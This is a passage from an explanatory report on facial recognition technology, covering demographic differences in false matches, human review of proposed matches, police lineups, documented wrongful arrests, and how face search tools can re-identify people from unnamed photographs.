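The mix of people in the probes also affects who is wrongly matched. The laboratory reweighted the results of its Cognitec searches at a threshold of 0.70 to reflect arrests in England and Wales. Black women made up 1% of the arrests but 9% of the top-ranked false candidates, while White men made up 69% of the arrests but 29% of those candidates. The test gallery held equal numbers of each group, which a real police gallery does not, so these shares would differ in practice.

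The make-up of the gallery may also explain why volunteers over 41 had the lowest FPIR with Cognitec, although NIST finds higher FMRs for older people. Three-quarters of the mugshots showed people aged about 40 or younger, so older volunteers had fewer people of their own age to be falsely matched with.

The Idemia algorithm made no errors at any threshold between 3052 and 3981. Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities* reports that the Home Office described it as having "no statistically significant bias". But the test included only 60 Black women. By the rule of 3, finding no false matches among 60 people cannot rule out that 5% of the wider group would have one. At the looser threshold in the table, the differences among the six groups of men and women fell just short of statistical significance.

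The Corsight test had the same problem at a threshold of 55, which some police deployments have used. It produced only seven false alerts, from three people. At a threshold of 50, with a watchlist of 18,000, the laboratory expects a false alert for one in 1,900 passers-by overall but one in 375 Black women. Police guidance suggests a limit of one in 1,000, so the laboratory judged that setting inequitable.

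Its earlier test of the NEC system that London's police use found a similar pattern. Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition* reports significantly more false positives among Black subjects at thresholds of 0.58 and 0.56. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy notes that the differences were not significant at 0.6 or above. London's police used a threshold of 0.64 in 2026.

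The still photographs in the Cognitec and Idemia tests had about 200 pixels between the eyes, far more than in a typical surveillance image. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which draws on a Guardian report, says inspectors found that police had searched with blurred images and pictures showing several people.

### Synthetic faces in surveillance conditions

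Geradts, who works at the Netherlands Forensic Institute, generated passport photographs of 4,991 fictional people from 18 ancestry groups, balanced by sex and age. An image editor placed each person in 13 everyday scenes, such as a shop or a street at night. Geradts then degraded these pictures into CCTV stills with faces about 64 or 32 pixels wide, and simulated video from six kinds of camera. Eight recognisers compared 689,484 pairs of images. One was a commercial system that forensic laboratories use. When a pair showed two different people, they were always of the same ancestry and sex.

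Each recogniser had one threshold per type of image, set for an overall FMR of one in 1,000. On passport photographs, the FMR hardly differed between groups. On CCTV stills and video, European faces had almost no false matches, while the FMR for Afro-Caribbean, Indonesian, South Asian and Southeast Asian faces was two to three times the average. Women had 1.4 times the rate of men, and people aged 60 to 74 had twice the average.

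Largely the same groups had the most false matches with each recogniser. Fifteen of the 18 groups had either more false matches than average in all seven systems with complete results, or fewer in all seven. The newest recogniser gave the best likelihood ratios on CCTV stills but had the largest differences between groups on video, so better accuracy did not make results more equal across groups.

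Geradts also converted scores to likelihood ratios (LRs) using one calibration for everyone. Compared with separate calibrations for each group, this made LRs about two times too high for Indonesian faces and about 2.6 times too low for Northern European faces, relative to the average group. For example, a score that correctly gives an LR of 1,000 for the average group should give about 470 for an Indonesian face and 2,600 for a Northern European one, a more than fivefold difference that is hidden when results are averaged over all groups.

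Separate calibrations for each ancestry group are not a practical remedy, because the laboratory would have to establish the suspect's ancestry and use it in calculating the strength of the evidence. In this study, separate calibrations also did not improve the likelihood ratios overall.

Dropping images in which the software detected no face could have hidden much of the problem, because it would have excluded many of the pictures on which the groups differ most. At its default setting, the commercial system found no face in 22% of the images, mostly small faces in CCTV stills and video. Lowering the minimum face size cut this to 3.3%. Among the open-source systems, the main detector alone missed 14.9%, and adding a second detector reduced that to 3.4%.

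Look-alikes caused errors even on passport photographs. Geradts made "twins" by generating two people from the same description, and the recognisers wrongly matched 47% to 66% of these pairs. Among pairs of look-alikes, 74% to 84% received a likelihood ratio above 1, which wrongly favours a match, and 7% to 9% received one above 100. Because the twins were generated, these rates may not apply to real twins.

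### Real faces and a second generator

Differences between groups of synthetic faces could come from the image generator rather than the recogniser, so Geradts repeated the tests on three collections of real photographs: FairFace, BFW and RFW. FairFace has no identity labels, so it could be used to measure only false matches. BFW and RFW have several pictures of each person. The table gives each group's FMR relative to the median group for FairFace and relative to the average for BFW and RFW.

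| Group | FairFace, commercial system | BFW, six open networks | RFW, six open networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Asian | 1.2 (East), 2.1 (Southeast) | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Black | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| White | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

White faces had by far the lowest false match rate in every collection, and Indian faces always had an above-average rate. The ranking of the other groups varied between collections. Geradts concludes that results on both BFW and RFW confirm inflated likelihood ratios for African faces, but on BFW the shift for Black faces was zero.

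The LRs of the most overstated and most understated groups differed by a factor of 6 to 15 on BFW, depending on the network, but by only about 2 on RFW. Geradts explains that mated and non-mated scores lie far apart on RFW's good-quality pictures, which leaves little room for a shift.

A second generator, given 1,008 of the same descriptions, reduced the differences in LRs from between five- and ninefold to between two- and threefold, roughly half as large on the logarithmic scale that Geradts used. Its faces also looked more alike in general, and its ranking of the groups agreed less well with the ranking for real faces.

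The first generator produced less varied faces for some groups than for others. Geradts discarded 70% of the West African candidates as near-duplicates, compared with 26% of the Northern European ones. The generated faces were also more alike than real ones, and this excess similarity was about twice as large for non-White groups as for White ones. That would raise the non-White groups' false match rates regardless of the recogniser.

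The synthetic passport result is weak evidence that false matches on real passport photographs do not differ between groups, because NIST found large differences on real portraits. Geradts removed anyone whose passport photograph scored 0.5 or more against another person's, which may have excluded many of the pairs that would have produced false matches. NIST also used a threshold about 30 times as strict, and differences between groups tend to grow with strictness.

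Synthetic faces are useful for finding out which groups a recogniser is likely to confuse, comparing systems and testing remedies, since a laboratory can make as many as it needs and share them. They cannot supply an error rate for casework, because simulated blur and compression only partly reproduce those of a real camera, and the generated people do not age or vary their expressions as real people do. Geradts recommends checking any synthetic test against real faces and faces from a second generator.

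### Possible causes

Training data is a likely cause. A network trained on few people from a group may not learn the features that distinguish them from one another. The Federation of American Scientists report cites a 2011 study in which Western algorithms did better on Caucasian faces and East Asian algorithms did better on East Asian faces. But balanced training sets have not always produced equal results, and balance is hard to define. One collection had equal numbers of pictures from four groups but showed Asian and Indian faces at a larger size.

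Poor image quality does not explain most of the difference in false matches. When Geradts corrected for quality, age, sex, glasses, headwear and facial hair, the effect of ancestry on scores for pairs of different people fell only from 0.42 to 0.35 standard deviations. Adding image quality to the calibration made one network's likelihood ratios on video much more accurate but did not change the differences between groups.

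According to NIST, bad exposure, such as underexposed dark skin or overexposed fair skin, mainly causes misses. The mugshot studies described earlier linked false matches to both people having beards, and misses to hair across the face. Accuracy fell more for women than for men when the probe photos were blurred.

NIST says false matches occur mainly because faces are anatomically similar, but how similar two faces are to a network depends on what it has learned to measure. NIST also reports results for a second algorithm on the same photographs and gallery that produced the 200-fold difference for East Asian women. Its FPIR for every group was at most three times that for Eastern European women. Anatomy, hair and lighting were the same for both algorithms, so the first algorithm must account for much of the larger difference. This fits with training data as a cause but does not prove it,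 because developers rarely disclose what they trained on.

### Adjusting the scores

Score normalisation tries to reduce the differences without asking which group a person belongs to. The system compares each probe with a fixed set of other people's faces, called a cohort, and calculates

normalised score = (score − average cohort score) / standard deviation of the cohort scores

Suppose two probes each score 0.40 against a gallery photograph. The first averages 0.25 against the cohort and the second 0.15, both with a standard deviation of 0.05. Their normalised scores are 3 and 5. The first probe resembles many people, so the same raw score is weaker evidence of a match.

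Geradts used a cohort of 600 faces. One version of the method used all of them, and another used only the 100 most similar to the probe. On synthetic video, the highest group false match rate was 33 times the lowest with the full cohort, and 12 times the lowest with the top 100. The difference in likelihood ratios fell from more than fivefold to just over twofold, and misses fell from 53% to 30%. The difference between women and men did not shrink.

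On FairFace pictures degraded to CCTV quality, the same version reduced the ratio between the highest and lowest groups from 3.2–3.9 to 1.8–2.3. It also narrowed the difference between women and men on these pictures, but slightly widened that difference on BFW.

More equal error rates did not prevent misleading LRs. Geradts calibrated the commercial system on synthetic CCTV stills and tested it on SCface, a collection of real surveillance pictures of 130 people. With the whole cohort, the LRs were almost as good as those from a calibration on SCface itself, and only 0.5% of pairs received misleading LRs. With the top-100 version, 4% to 7% of pairs of strangers received an LR above 1. SCface has too few people, and too many of one ancestry, to show whether the whole-cohort version treated different groups equally. Geradts chose that version after comparing several combinations, so it still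 needs testing on other surveillance pictures.

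## Human checking of proposed matches

Police usually have a person check a proposed match before anyone acts on it. An examiner reviews the software's candidates, a detective investigates the one the examiner picks, and a witness may then view a photo lineup. Merino, Pangelinan and colleagues (2025), in *Peepers & Pixels*, quote guidelines from US police chiefs that describe the examiner's review as "arguably the most important" step.

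People catch many false matches, but fewer when the face is small or the wrong person is a close look-alike. Searches of large galleries tend to return close look-alikes. Recognising a friend in a bad photograph is much easier than deciding whether two pictures show the same stranger, so everyday experience is a poor guide to how well people check matches.

### Comparing small faces

Merino and colleagues tested 100 university students and employees with no training in face comparison. Each person saw 320 pairs of mugshots of Black and White men, half of which showed the same man. One picture in each pair was full size. The team had shrunk the other until the pupils were 30, 20, 15, 10 or 5 pixels apart, then enlarged it. To imitate the candidates that a search returns, the team used an ArcFace matcher to find difficult pairs, in which different men had high similarity scores or pictures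 of the same man had low ones. Participants had 15 seconds to judge whether a pair showed the same man, answering "no", "probably not", "unsure", "probably yes" or "yes".

| Pixels between the eyes | Right answers, same man | Right answers, different men | Average certainty | Right answers by ArcFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 64.1% | 68.2% | 79.3% | 96.9% |
| 20 | 63.3% | 63.5% | 78.5% | 98.4% |
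| 15 | 54.3% | 62.5% | 78.0% | 100% |
| 10 | 44.0% | 57.4% | 77.0% | 95.3% |
| 5 | 29.0% | 42.7% | 70.7% | 26.6% |

In the certainty score, a plain "yes" or "no" counts as 1, a "probably" as 0.5 and "unsure" as 0. As resolution dropped from 30 to 5 pixels, overall accuracy fell from 66% to 36%, but certainty fell only from 79% to 71%. A reviewer's confidence was therefore little help in telling whether the picture was good enough to judge.

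Merino and colleagues describe accuracy as at chance level with 10 pixels and below it with 5. That is slightly too harsh, because an "unsure" answer could never count as right. The certainty scores imply that at most 29% of answers at 5 pixels were "unsure", so people who did choose were right no more than about half the time, which is what guessing would give. At 10 pixels, people who chose could have been right up to 66% of the time. By the formula for group photographs, each face gets about 10 pixels when 13 people stand in a row in a shared copy 1,080 pixels wide.

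With a threshold set for one false match in 10,000, the ArcFace matcher was far more accurate than people at every size except the smallest. With 30 pixels between the eyes, it rejected 94% of the pairs of photographs that showed different people, while human reviewers rejected 68%. A reviewer less accurate than the software can catch some of its errors, but will also overrule many of its correct decisions.

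People make mistakes even when comparing sharp photographs. In the Kent Face Matching Test, which Merino and colleagues summarise, untrained people compared passport-style pictures with student ID photographs taken months apart and got 66% right. Training helps when the images show enough detail. In a test by Norell and colleagues, forensic experts were right 94% to 99% of the time with the best surveillance images, but only 45% to 54% of the time with the worst.

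### Why better software leaves harder errors

A weak algorithm may match two strangers because the lighting or their expressions are similar, and a reviewer can often see at once that the faces differ. A better algorithm does not make those mistakes, so its false matches are mostly between people who look alike.

Suppose an old algorithm produces 100 false matches, 90 of them obvious and 10 between close look-alikes. A reviewer who catches all the obvious errors and half of the look-alikes stops 95% of the false matches. If a new algorithm produces only the 10 look-alikes, the same reviewer stops 50%. Five errors get through in both cases. The reviewer is as skilled as before, but anyone relying on the old 95% figure would trust matches that pass review too much.

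By contrast, a ranked list without a threshold has the same number of places however good the algorithm is. A stronger algorithm fills them with look-alikes rather than vaguely similar people. Clothier and colleagues (2024) compared examiners' decisions on lists from older and newer algorithms. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues, 2026) reports that, with the newer algorithms, examiners less often picked the right person when that person was on the list and less often rejected the whole list when the person was absent.

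Even with older software, professional examiners were right only about 70% of the time when they compared a probe with the eight most similar faces from more than a million passport photographs. In a study of Australian government face examiners, lengthening the candidate list from 10 faces to 50 or 100 increased false alarms and reduced correct picks.

### Reviewers and the threshold

Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, tested whether reviewers also find errors harder to catch at strict thresholds. They ran four commercial algorithms of similar accuracy on good passport-style photographs and selected pairs of strangers with high scores in three ranges. Scores in the loosest range were high enough to cause a false match at a false match rate (FMR) of one in 1,000, but not at one in 10,000. The strictest range ran from one in 100,000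 to one in a million.

The reviewers were 801 untrained volunteers. Each saw 12 pairs from one algorithm: three false matches from each of the three ranges, and three true matches. They did not know what the algorithm had decided. They wrongly accepted 8.5% of the false matches in the loosest range, about 10% in the middle one and 21% in the strictest. They also rejected, or were unsure about, a third of the true matches.

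A strict threshold is still much safer. At an FMR of one in 1,000, a million comparisons of strangers give 1,000 false matches, of which reviewers with these error rates would accept about 90. At one in 100,000, they give ten false matches, of which reviewers would accept about two. But a search of millions of photographs produces many false matches even at the strict threshold, and nearly all are of the hard kind.

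In the test, reviewers said "same person" for 67% of the true matches and 21% of the hardest false ones, so approval was about three times as likely if the match was true. In the earlier example of police searches without a threshold, where the top name was right 20% of the time, a reviewer's approval would raise that probability to about 44%. Approval may be stronger evidence in an ordinary case, because the true matches in the test were also difficult, and weaker evidence when the probe is blurred.

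Reviewers' errors also depended on the algorithm. Reviewers accepted about 17% of the strictest-range false matches from two algorithms and about 29% of those from the worst, according to Edakoth and colleagues' statistics. Edakoth and colleagues recommend that buyers consider how well people can catch an algorithm's errors, as well as how many it makes. The advice is sensible, but the evidence for this ranking of algorithms is weak. Each algorithm's result in the strictest range comes from three pairs of faces, so one striking resemblance could account for much of the difference. The source collection was also small for such strict thresholds. It gave each algorithm a little over two million comparisons, of which only about 20 would fall in the strictest range.

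Edakoth and colleagues expect trained examiners to do better. But accuracy may be lower in real reviews, because the photographs are usually worse and reviewers usually know that the software has proposed a match. Knowing this can make them too ready to agree with it, which psychologists call automation bias.

### Lineups built around a look-alike

After an examiner chooses a candidate, police often show a witness that person's photograph alongside photographs of five "fillers", people they know to be innocent. The lineup is meant to be a separate check. But if the candidate is innocent, the software selected them because they resembled the culprit, while the fillers only have to resemble the description or the candidate.

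Argueta and colleagues tested how the size of the gallery affects this check. They chose eight Black men from the MORPH mugshots to serve as culprits. For each culprit, an ArcFace matcher searched galleries of 500, 5,000 and about 24,000 photographs that did not include him, and returned the most similar man from each. That innocent man was the suspect in a lineup. Every lineup for a given culprit used the same five fillers, who ranked 21st to 25th in similarity to him in the gallery of 5,000.

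The witnesses were 104 students at the University of Notre Dame, who each viewed six lineups. Before each lineup, a student studied a photograph of the culprit and sorted eight more into those of him and those of other men, which took one to five minutes. After a one-minute break, the student saw the six lineup photographs one at a time, said yes or no to each, and rated their confidence from 1 to 10. Some lineups contained the real culprit.

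| In the suspect's place | Similarity to the culprit | Chose that man | Chose a filler | Chose nobody | Confidence when choosing someone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The culprit | – | 54.9% | 14.7% | 30.4% | 7.5 |
| Top wrong result from 500 | 0.18 | 8.2% | 32.2% | 59.6% | 5.8 |
| Top wrong result from 5,000 | 0.25 | 8.7% | 34.1% | 57.2% | 5.4 |
| Top wrong result from about 24,000 | 0.41 | 20.2% | 42.3% | 37.5% | 6.2 |

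Students chose the innocent suspect more than twice as often when he came from the largest gallery. Choosing a filler is also a mistake, but a harmless one, since police know that fillers are innocent. If the students who chose somebody had picked at random, they would have chosen the suspect one time in six. They chose him one time in five with the two smaller galleries, so the lineup worked almost as intended, but nearly one time in three with the largest.

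This happened because the men from the largest gallery stood out from the fillers. Their similarity scores with the culprit were much higher than those of men from smaller galleries, but their scores with the fillers were no higher.

The confidence result is less clear than the study's summary suggests. Students who chose someone from a lineup drawn from the largest gallery were more confident than those given lineups from the 5,000-photograph gallery, but not significantly more than those given lineups from the 500-photograph one. The ratings also include those of students who chose fillers. Students were most confident when the real culprit was in the lineup, so their confidence was somewhat informative.

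A witness's choice is weaker evidence when the suspect comes from a large gallery. Students chose the culprit in 54.9% of lineups and the look-alike from the 500-photograph gallery in 8.2%, a likelihood ratio of nearly 7. For the look-alike from the largest gallery, the ratio was 2.7. An investigator also cannot multiply that ratio by the one for an examiner's approval, because the two judgments are not independent: the examiner and the witness are both reacting to the same resemblance.

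The experiment was small, and the 20.2% comes from 21 choices in 104 lineups. Those lineups used only six look-alikes, so one or two exceptionally close ones could have raised the figure. All the suspects were Black men, and all the witnesses were students at one university. The largest gallery came from a later version of MORPH, and two of the six culprits in those lineups did not appear in the first round of the experiment. The students studied the culprit's face for longer than many witnesses can, and had to remember it for minutes rather than weeks.

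Argueta and colleagues expect the effect to be larger in real searches. That is plausible because a gallery of millions would contain closer look-alikes, but the experiment cannot show how much larger the effect would be. Choices of the innocent man hardly changed between 500 and 5,000 photographs and then more than doubled. This pattern is too irregular to extrapolate to a gallery 2,000 times the size.

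### Robert Williams

The best-documented wrongful arrest is that of Robert Williams, who sued the Detroit police and later settled. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023) gives his account, and Merino and colleagues use the court papers to describe the search. Michael King, one of those colleagues, also worked on the lineup study and wrote an expert report for the case.

In October 2018, a man stole five watches from a Detroit shop. Security cameras filmed him from above, in poor light and with a baseball cap shading his face. Five months later, a detective sent a still from the footage for a search. The Michigan State Police used two algorithms to compare it with about 49 million photographs, and each returned 243 candidates.

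One algorithm ranked the photograph from Williams's expired driving licence ninth, and the other did not return it. Neither returned his current licence photograph, which was also in the gallery. Bhatta and colleagues' work on ranks suggests that these results should have counted against a match. The state's analyst rated the still as poor but searched with it anyway, then chose Williams from the list, so both the check on image quality and the review of candidates failed.

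The report to Detroit said in capital letters that it was not a positive identification or probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest. It left out the similarity score and the other candidates, and according to the ACLU, nobody in Detroit asked for them.

The lineup failed next. Shop employees did not take part, so the detective showed six photographs to a security consultant who had never seen the thief in person. She had watched the same footage, already knew that face recognition had produced a match, and held a still from the video while she compared the faces. Her choice of Williams therefore repeated the software's comparison and did not draw on anyone's memory of the thief.

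The last checks depended on the detective's warrant request, which called the search result a "hit" and did not mention that the consultant was not an eyewitness. A sergeant from the timekeeping office, who had no experience of investigations, approved the request. Neither the prosecutors nor the magistrate received the video. Police arrested Williams outside his home in January 2020 and held him for about 30 hours. He had been driving home from work during the theft, but no one had checked where he was. Detroit's police chief later called the investigation "clearly sloppy, sloppy".

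### Porcha Woodruff

Three years later, the same force arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking. Argueta and colleagues describe how a search with a surveillance image returned an old booking photograph of her. Police then put a different picture of her in the lineup, from an old driving licence, although a newer one existed. This time the witness was the victim, who had seen the culprit but still wrongly identified Woodruff.

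Woodruff was eight months pregnant, but the victim's description of the carjacker had not mentioned a pregnancy. A visit before the arrest would have shown that she was pregnant, though a current photograph might not have. She spent ten hours in jail, and prosecutors later dropped the charges, Michigan Public (2025) reports.

### Robert Dillon

Robert Dillon's case, the Florida arrest that followed a "93% match", began similarly. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) alleges that an officer photographed a computer screen playing the restaurant's footage, and that a sergeant in a neighbouring force searched with those pictures or ones of similar quality. The face was partly in shadow and turned to one side. The sergeant emailed the 93% figure to the investigating officer, apparently without saying how many other candidates the search returned.

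The officer then collected evidence suggesting that Dillon was not the suspect. On the phone, Dillon denied involvement and said he had a scar from his hairline to his nose. The restaurant's manager said that the suspect was a regular customer, which did not fit a man who lived so far away. Licence plate readers had not recorded either of Dillon's vehicles in the county around the day of the crime. The lack of a record does not prove he was elsewhere, but combined with the other evidence it should have prompted more questions.

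More than two months after the incident, the manager also viewed a lineup and wrote that she was "100%" sure of Dillon. She had been busy during the incident and had not followed what the man said to the child. No one showed the photographs to the child.

According to the ACLU, the warrant application included the match and the manager's choice but left out the phone call, the plate search, the distance and the words "regular customer". It described the man she chose as the same man face recognition had identified, as though the two identifications confirmed each other. The judge who signed the warrant did not see the useful evidence the investigation had produced.

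### Angela Lipps

Police do not always use a lineup to check a proposed match. Ratanpal (2026) reports that a search using fake IDs from a fraud case led police in West Fargo, North Dakota, to Angela Lipps, a woman in Tennessee. Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma* (2026) reports that West Fargo police passed her name to the neighbouring Fargo police as a "potential suspect with similar features". A Fargo detective, also relying on resemblance, compared a surveillance video with her licence photograph and social media accounts, and she became a suspect.

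Lipps, who said she had never been to Fargo, spent more than five months in custody in 2025. FOX 9's *Tennessee grandmother jailed after AI facial recognition misidentifies her in fraud case* reports that she appeared in court in North Dakota on 31 October, but the detective did not learn she was in the state until 5 December. Prosecutors agreed within days of her interview to drop the charges. An ACLU lawyer told A&E that police already had the culprit's fingerprints and DNA.

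The ACLU counts 15 known wrongful arrests in the United States after false matches. In more than half, a witness picked the wrong person from a photo lineup. These are only the cases that became public, often because the person could prove an alibi or found a lawyer. Nobody has published the number of searches that led to arrests, so the count cannot show how often a match leads police to the wrong person.

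### "Only a lead"

Police forces reply that a match is a lead, like an anonymous tip, and that officers who arrest someone because of one have broken the rules. Jacksonville's sheriff, whose office ran the Dillon search, said he would probably throw out an officer who offered a face recognition hit as probable cause, because "that's not how it works". The sheriff's office that runs the database said results "are never 'matches'" and that the arresting force had been wrong.

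The reply is right about what a search can show. It also partly defends the technology, since checking alibis or comparing fingerprints could have cleared most of these people whatever the software returned. But the rule was already in writing in Dillon's case and did not prevent the arrest. The local force's policy required officers to rely on the agency's "own identity determination" but did not specify what that involved, so an officer could easily think a lineup was enough.

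Each person involved in an arrest can also say that someone else was responsible. The force that arrested Dillon said that only prosecutors decide whether to proceed with a warrant. Fox News' *Facial recognition error wrongfully imprisons grandmother* reports that Fargo's police chief said prosecutors and a judge had found probable cause to arrest Lipps. Ratanpal reports that the previous chief had admitted mistakes and apologised.

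### Rules that require other evidence

If Indiana police have used face recognition to identify a suspect, state law bars them from holding a lineup unless they have other evidence that the suspect committed the crime. Argueta and colleagues date the law to 2026, but the Indiana Office of Court Services' *Eyewitness identification procedures* (2025) gives its effective date as 1 July 2025. Police must also tell witnesses that the culprit may not be in the lineup and record how confident each witness is, according to the Innocence Project's *Indiana Passes First Eyewitness Identification Reform Bill*.

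If police must have other evidence before they hold a lineup, a witness's choice cannot be the only support for a false match. The American Psychological Association's guidelines similarly recommend that, for all lineups, police have evidence-based grounds to suspect a person before they show a witness that person's photograph.

The ACLU notes that Detroit also bars arrests based only on a face recognition search result followed by a lineup. At least twenty US jurisdictions, including San Francisco, Boston and Vermont, have banned police use of face recognition, and several states restrict it. ID Tech reports that a New Jersey committee has advanced a bill to limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants.

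Courts have not settled how much corroboration an arrest needs. In August 2025, Judge Levy ruled for the detective whom Woodruff had sued (*Order Granting Defendant’s Motion for Summary Judgment*). Levy called the arrest troubling, but found that Woodruff's lawyer had not shown a lack of probable cause. Michigan Chronicle's *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Over Wrongful Arrest of Pregnant Detroit Woman* reports that the lawyer was appealing.

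In November 2026, by contrast, the judge in Alain Vizcay Osorio's case in Kentucky refused at this stage to grant the detective qualified immunity, which protects officials from lawsuits unless they have broken clearly established law. The judge found "good reason" to think that no warrant would have been issued if the detective had fully explained how he identified Osorio. The ruling only lets the suit continue, and the detective denies wrongdoing.

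Osorio's suit concerns a match with nothing to support it, but in Woodruff's case the victim had also picked her from a lineup. The rulings do not settle whether a lineup that police built around a search result can count as independent support for that result.

A judge can ask for other evidence only if the warrant application reveals that the suspect's name came from a face search. Randal Quran Reid was jailed in Georgia over thefts in Louisiana, a state he had never visited. Biometric Update reports that the warrant applications in his case did not mention face recognition and attributed the identification to "a credible source". His lawsuit was settled for $200,000.

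## Linking unnamed photographs to people

Re-identification means linking an unnamed photograph to a name or to another record of the same person. It works by matching the faces in unnamed photographs with those in named ones. The face serves the same purpose as a customer number that appears in two databases and allows their records to be joined. It can link a person's accounts on different websites even if each account uses a different pseudonym.

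To name someone, a searcher needs access to a named photograph of that person, software that ranks it first, and a way to tell that the match is correct. If the searcher has access to such a photograph for 70% of people, the software ranks it first for 60% of those, and the searcher accepts 80% of the correct results, the searcher will name about 34% of people. Better matching software raises the 60%, and larger collections of pictures from the web raise the 70%.

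### Dating profiles and passers-by

In *Face Recognition and Privacy in the Age of Augmented Reality* (2014), Acquisti, Gross and Stutzman showed how well unnamed photographs could be linked to people using public profiles and off-the-shelf software. They first presented the work in 2011, when face matchers were much weaker than they are now.

Their first experiment used 5,818 profiles from one city on a US dating site whose members used pseudonyms. To identify them, the team used a search engine to collect the main photographs of about 275,000 Facebook profiles that probably belonged to people in the same city. This did not require logging in to Facebook. The software found 110,984 faces in these photographs and at least one face in 4,959 of the dating profiles. It made about 500 million comparisons in 15 hours, which would have taken a person almost two million hours. The team kept only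 the highest-scoring Facebook face for each dating profile.

The members had hidden their names, so the researchers had no list of correct matches and had at least five people judge each pair. A majority of the judges called 610 pairs a definite or likely match, which is 10.5% of the dating profiles. At least two-thirds agreed on 369 pairs, or 6.3%.

The lower figure is safer, because the wrong pairs were look-alikes, which untrained reviewers often accept. If a majority of reviewers had accepted only 5% of the wrong candidates, more than 200 of the 610 matches would be false, although the team rechecked disputed pairs. But the method also missed people it could have found, because it used only one Facebook photograph per profile and ignored every candidate below first place. Some of the dating site's members had no Facebook profile to match.

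In the second experiment, the team stopped people at the entrance to a college building and took three webcam pictures of each of the 93 who agreed to take part. The software compared these with 353,234 faces from the college's Facebook network and took about three seconds to return the ten most similar. For 31% of the volunteers, all three graders agreed that one of the ten faces was the right person's. When the volunteers looked at results from a smaller gallery, 33% recognised themselves.

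The highest possible share was about 89%, because some volunteers did not belong to the college's network. Almost half believed that strangers couldn't see their main profile photograph, but Facebook had made all such photographs public. One volunteer predicted that his privacy settings would prevent a match, but the software found him in a picture a friend had uploaded.

The third experiment tested what else the team could learn from a person's face. The team invited back the 29 people they had identified, and 18 replied. The team had guessed five interests from each person's profile, and an average of 3.7 were right. They had also fed birth dates and home towns into an algorithm that predicts the first five digits of a US Social Security number. It was right within two attempts for three of the 18 people and within four attempts for five. Two random guesses would succeed about 0.003% of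 the time.

These results apply only to people whom the software had already identified correctly. If the volunteers who did not reply were similar to those who did, four attempts would have produced the right digits for about 9% of all 93. The United States began assigning the numbers at random in 2011, so this method does not work for numbers issued since then. Names, interests and home towns are still as easy to read from a profile as they were at the time of the study.

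Acquisti and colleagues pointed out that they had used well-lit frontal photographs and galleries from a single city and a single college. They expected more false matches in larger galleries.

### Face search engines

With a face search engine, a searcher no longer needs to guess where someone lives. In *Ein Verbot, das niemand durchsetzt*, Köver (2026) describes how a PimEyes user uploads one photograph, ticks a few boxes to accept the terms, and within seconds gets similar faces from across the web, with links to the pages where they appear. Köver notes that these pages very probably lead to names, home towns and employers, although PimEyes itself does not return names. In Germany, a subscription that allows 75 searches a day costs €32.90 a month.

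PimEyes' *Face Recognition Search Engine and Reverse Image Search* presents the service as a way for people to find pictures of themselves. It claims a gallery of more than 10 billion images, and an accuracy of 99.5% in one place and 98% in another. Neither figure is very informative without the false match rate (FMR) and the type of photograph tested. In a gallery of that size, even an FMR of one in a billion would produce about ten false matches per search on average.

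Clearview AI sells a similar service to police. Vlačihová's article about Clearview and PimEyes, *60 miliard tváří*, puts the scale at 60 billion faces in its headline. Lacsina's *This AI can search the web and piece together your life* reports that in September 2026 Clearview was testing a tool that starts from a face match and looks for the person's possible addresses, employers, aliases, associates and social media accounts. Acquisti and colleagues had to build their own chain from a face match to personal information for their third experiment.

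Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that build or expand face recognition databases through untargeted scraping of pictures from the internet or surveillance footage. Köver thinks PimEyes very likely relies on such scraping. But Germany did not name an authority to enforce the ban until the summer of 2026. By October, PimEyes was still online. The authority had received one complaint about it and would not say whether it was investigating.

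Clearview is contesting a fine from Britain's data protection regulator. Burt (2026), in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*, reports that the company denies that its technology monitors people's behaviour and argues that an order to delete data could end its business. Without its gallery, Clearview's matcher would have nothing to search.

Police can also re-identify people using their own gallery. epicenter.works' *Austrian Data Protection Authority finds police's use of ex post facial recognition* describes a case in which Austrian police compared a protest photograph with more than 600,000 faces and opened a criminal investigation into an innocent person. The country's data protection authority ruled that the police had acted unlawfully. The account comes from the campaign group that brought the complaint.

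### Camera glasses

Camera glasses make it easier to get a good photograph of a stranger because they capture the face from the front and from a metre or two away, while security cameras often film people from above and at a distance. *Facial Recognition Glasses* (2026), a blog post by CaraComp, which sells face recognition software, describes a demonstration by two Harvard students on a train. They looked at strangers through smart glasses and saw their names, home addresses and family members listed on a phone. The students combined the camera with face-matching software and the websites of data brokers, which sell personal details. The demonstration showed that this can work, but not how often it fails or names the wrong person.

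In June 2026, WIRED reported that Meta had put code for a face recognition feature called NameTag into the app that runs its Ray-Ban glasses. According to Horne's (2026) summary of the report, *Meta’s smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize*, the feature appeared to be designed to identify people in front of the camera. Meta had added core parts of it as early as January but had not switched it on, and said it was only exploring the technology. Dellinger (2026) writes in *Meta Removes Face-Recognition System From Its Smart Glasses, Is Mad About it* that the app had reached more than 50 million devices and that Meta reportedly removed the code a day after WIRED's report.

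Acquisti and colleagues mention a separate, earlier app from 2014, also called NameTag, that matched faces with online profiles, including those on dating sites. Its developers wanted to offer it on Google's Glass headset, but Google had banned face recognition apps on the device.

Meta does use face recognition for narrower purposes. According to its *How we are using facial recognition technology on images*, the company looks for public figures' faces in suspected scam adverts. When someone loses access to an account, it also compares their video selfie with the account's profile photographs. Neither use identifies one member to another. Facebook's members had uploaded more than 250 billion photographs by the time of Acquisti and colleagues' paper, so what the glasses can do depends largely on whether Meta lets them search its collection.

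### General AI models

AI models that process both images and text can compare two faces, but open models do it much less accurately than dedicated matchers. *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Recognition* (Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel, 2025) tested whether 27 open models could tell if two photographs showed the same person. On Labeled Faces in the Wild, the best open model was right 93% of the time and a dedicated matcher 99.8%. On photographs taken 30 years apart, the same two scored 66% and 98%. Many of the open models did no better than guessing.

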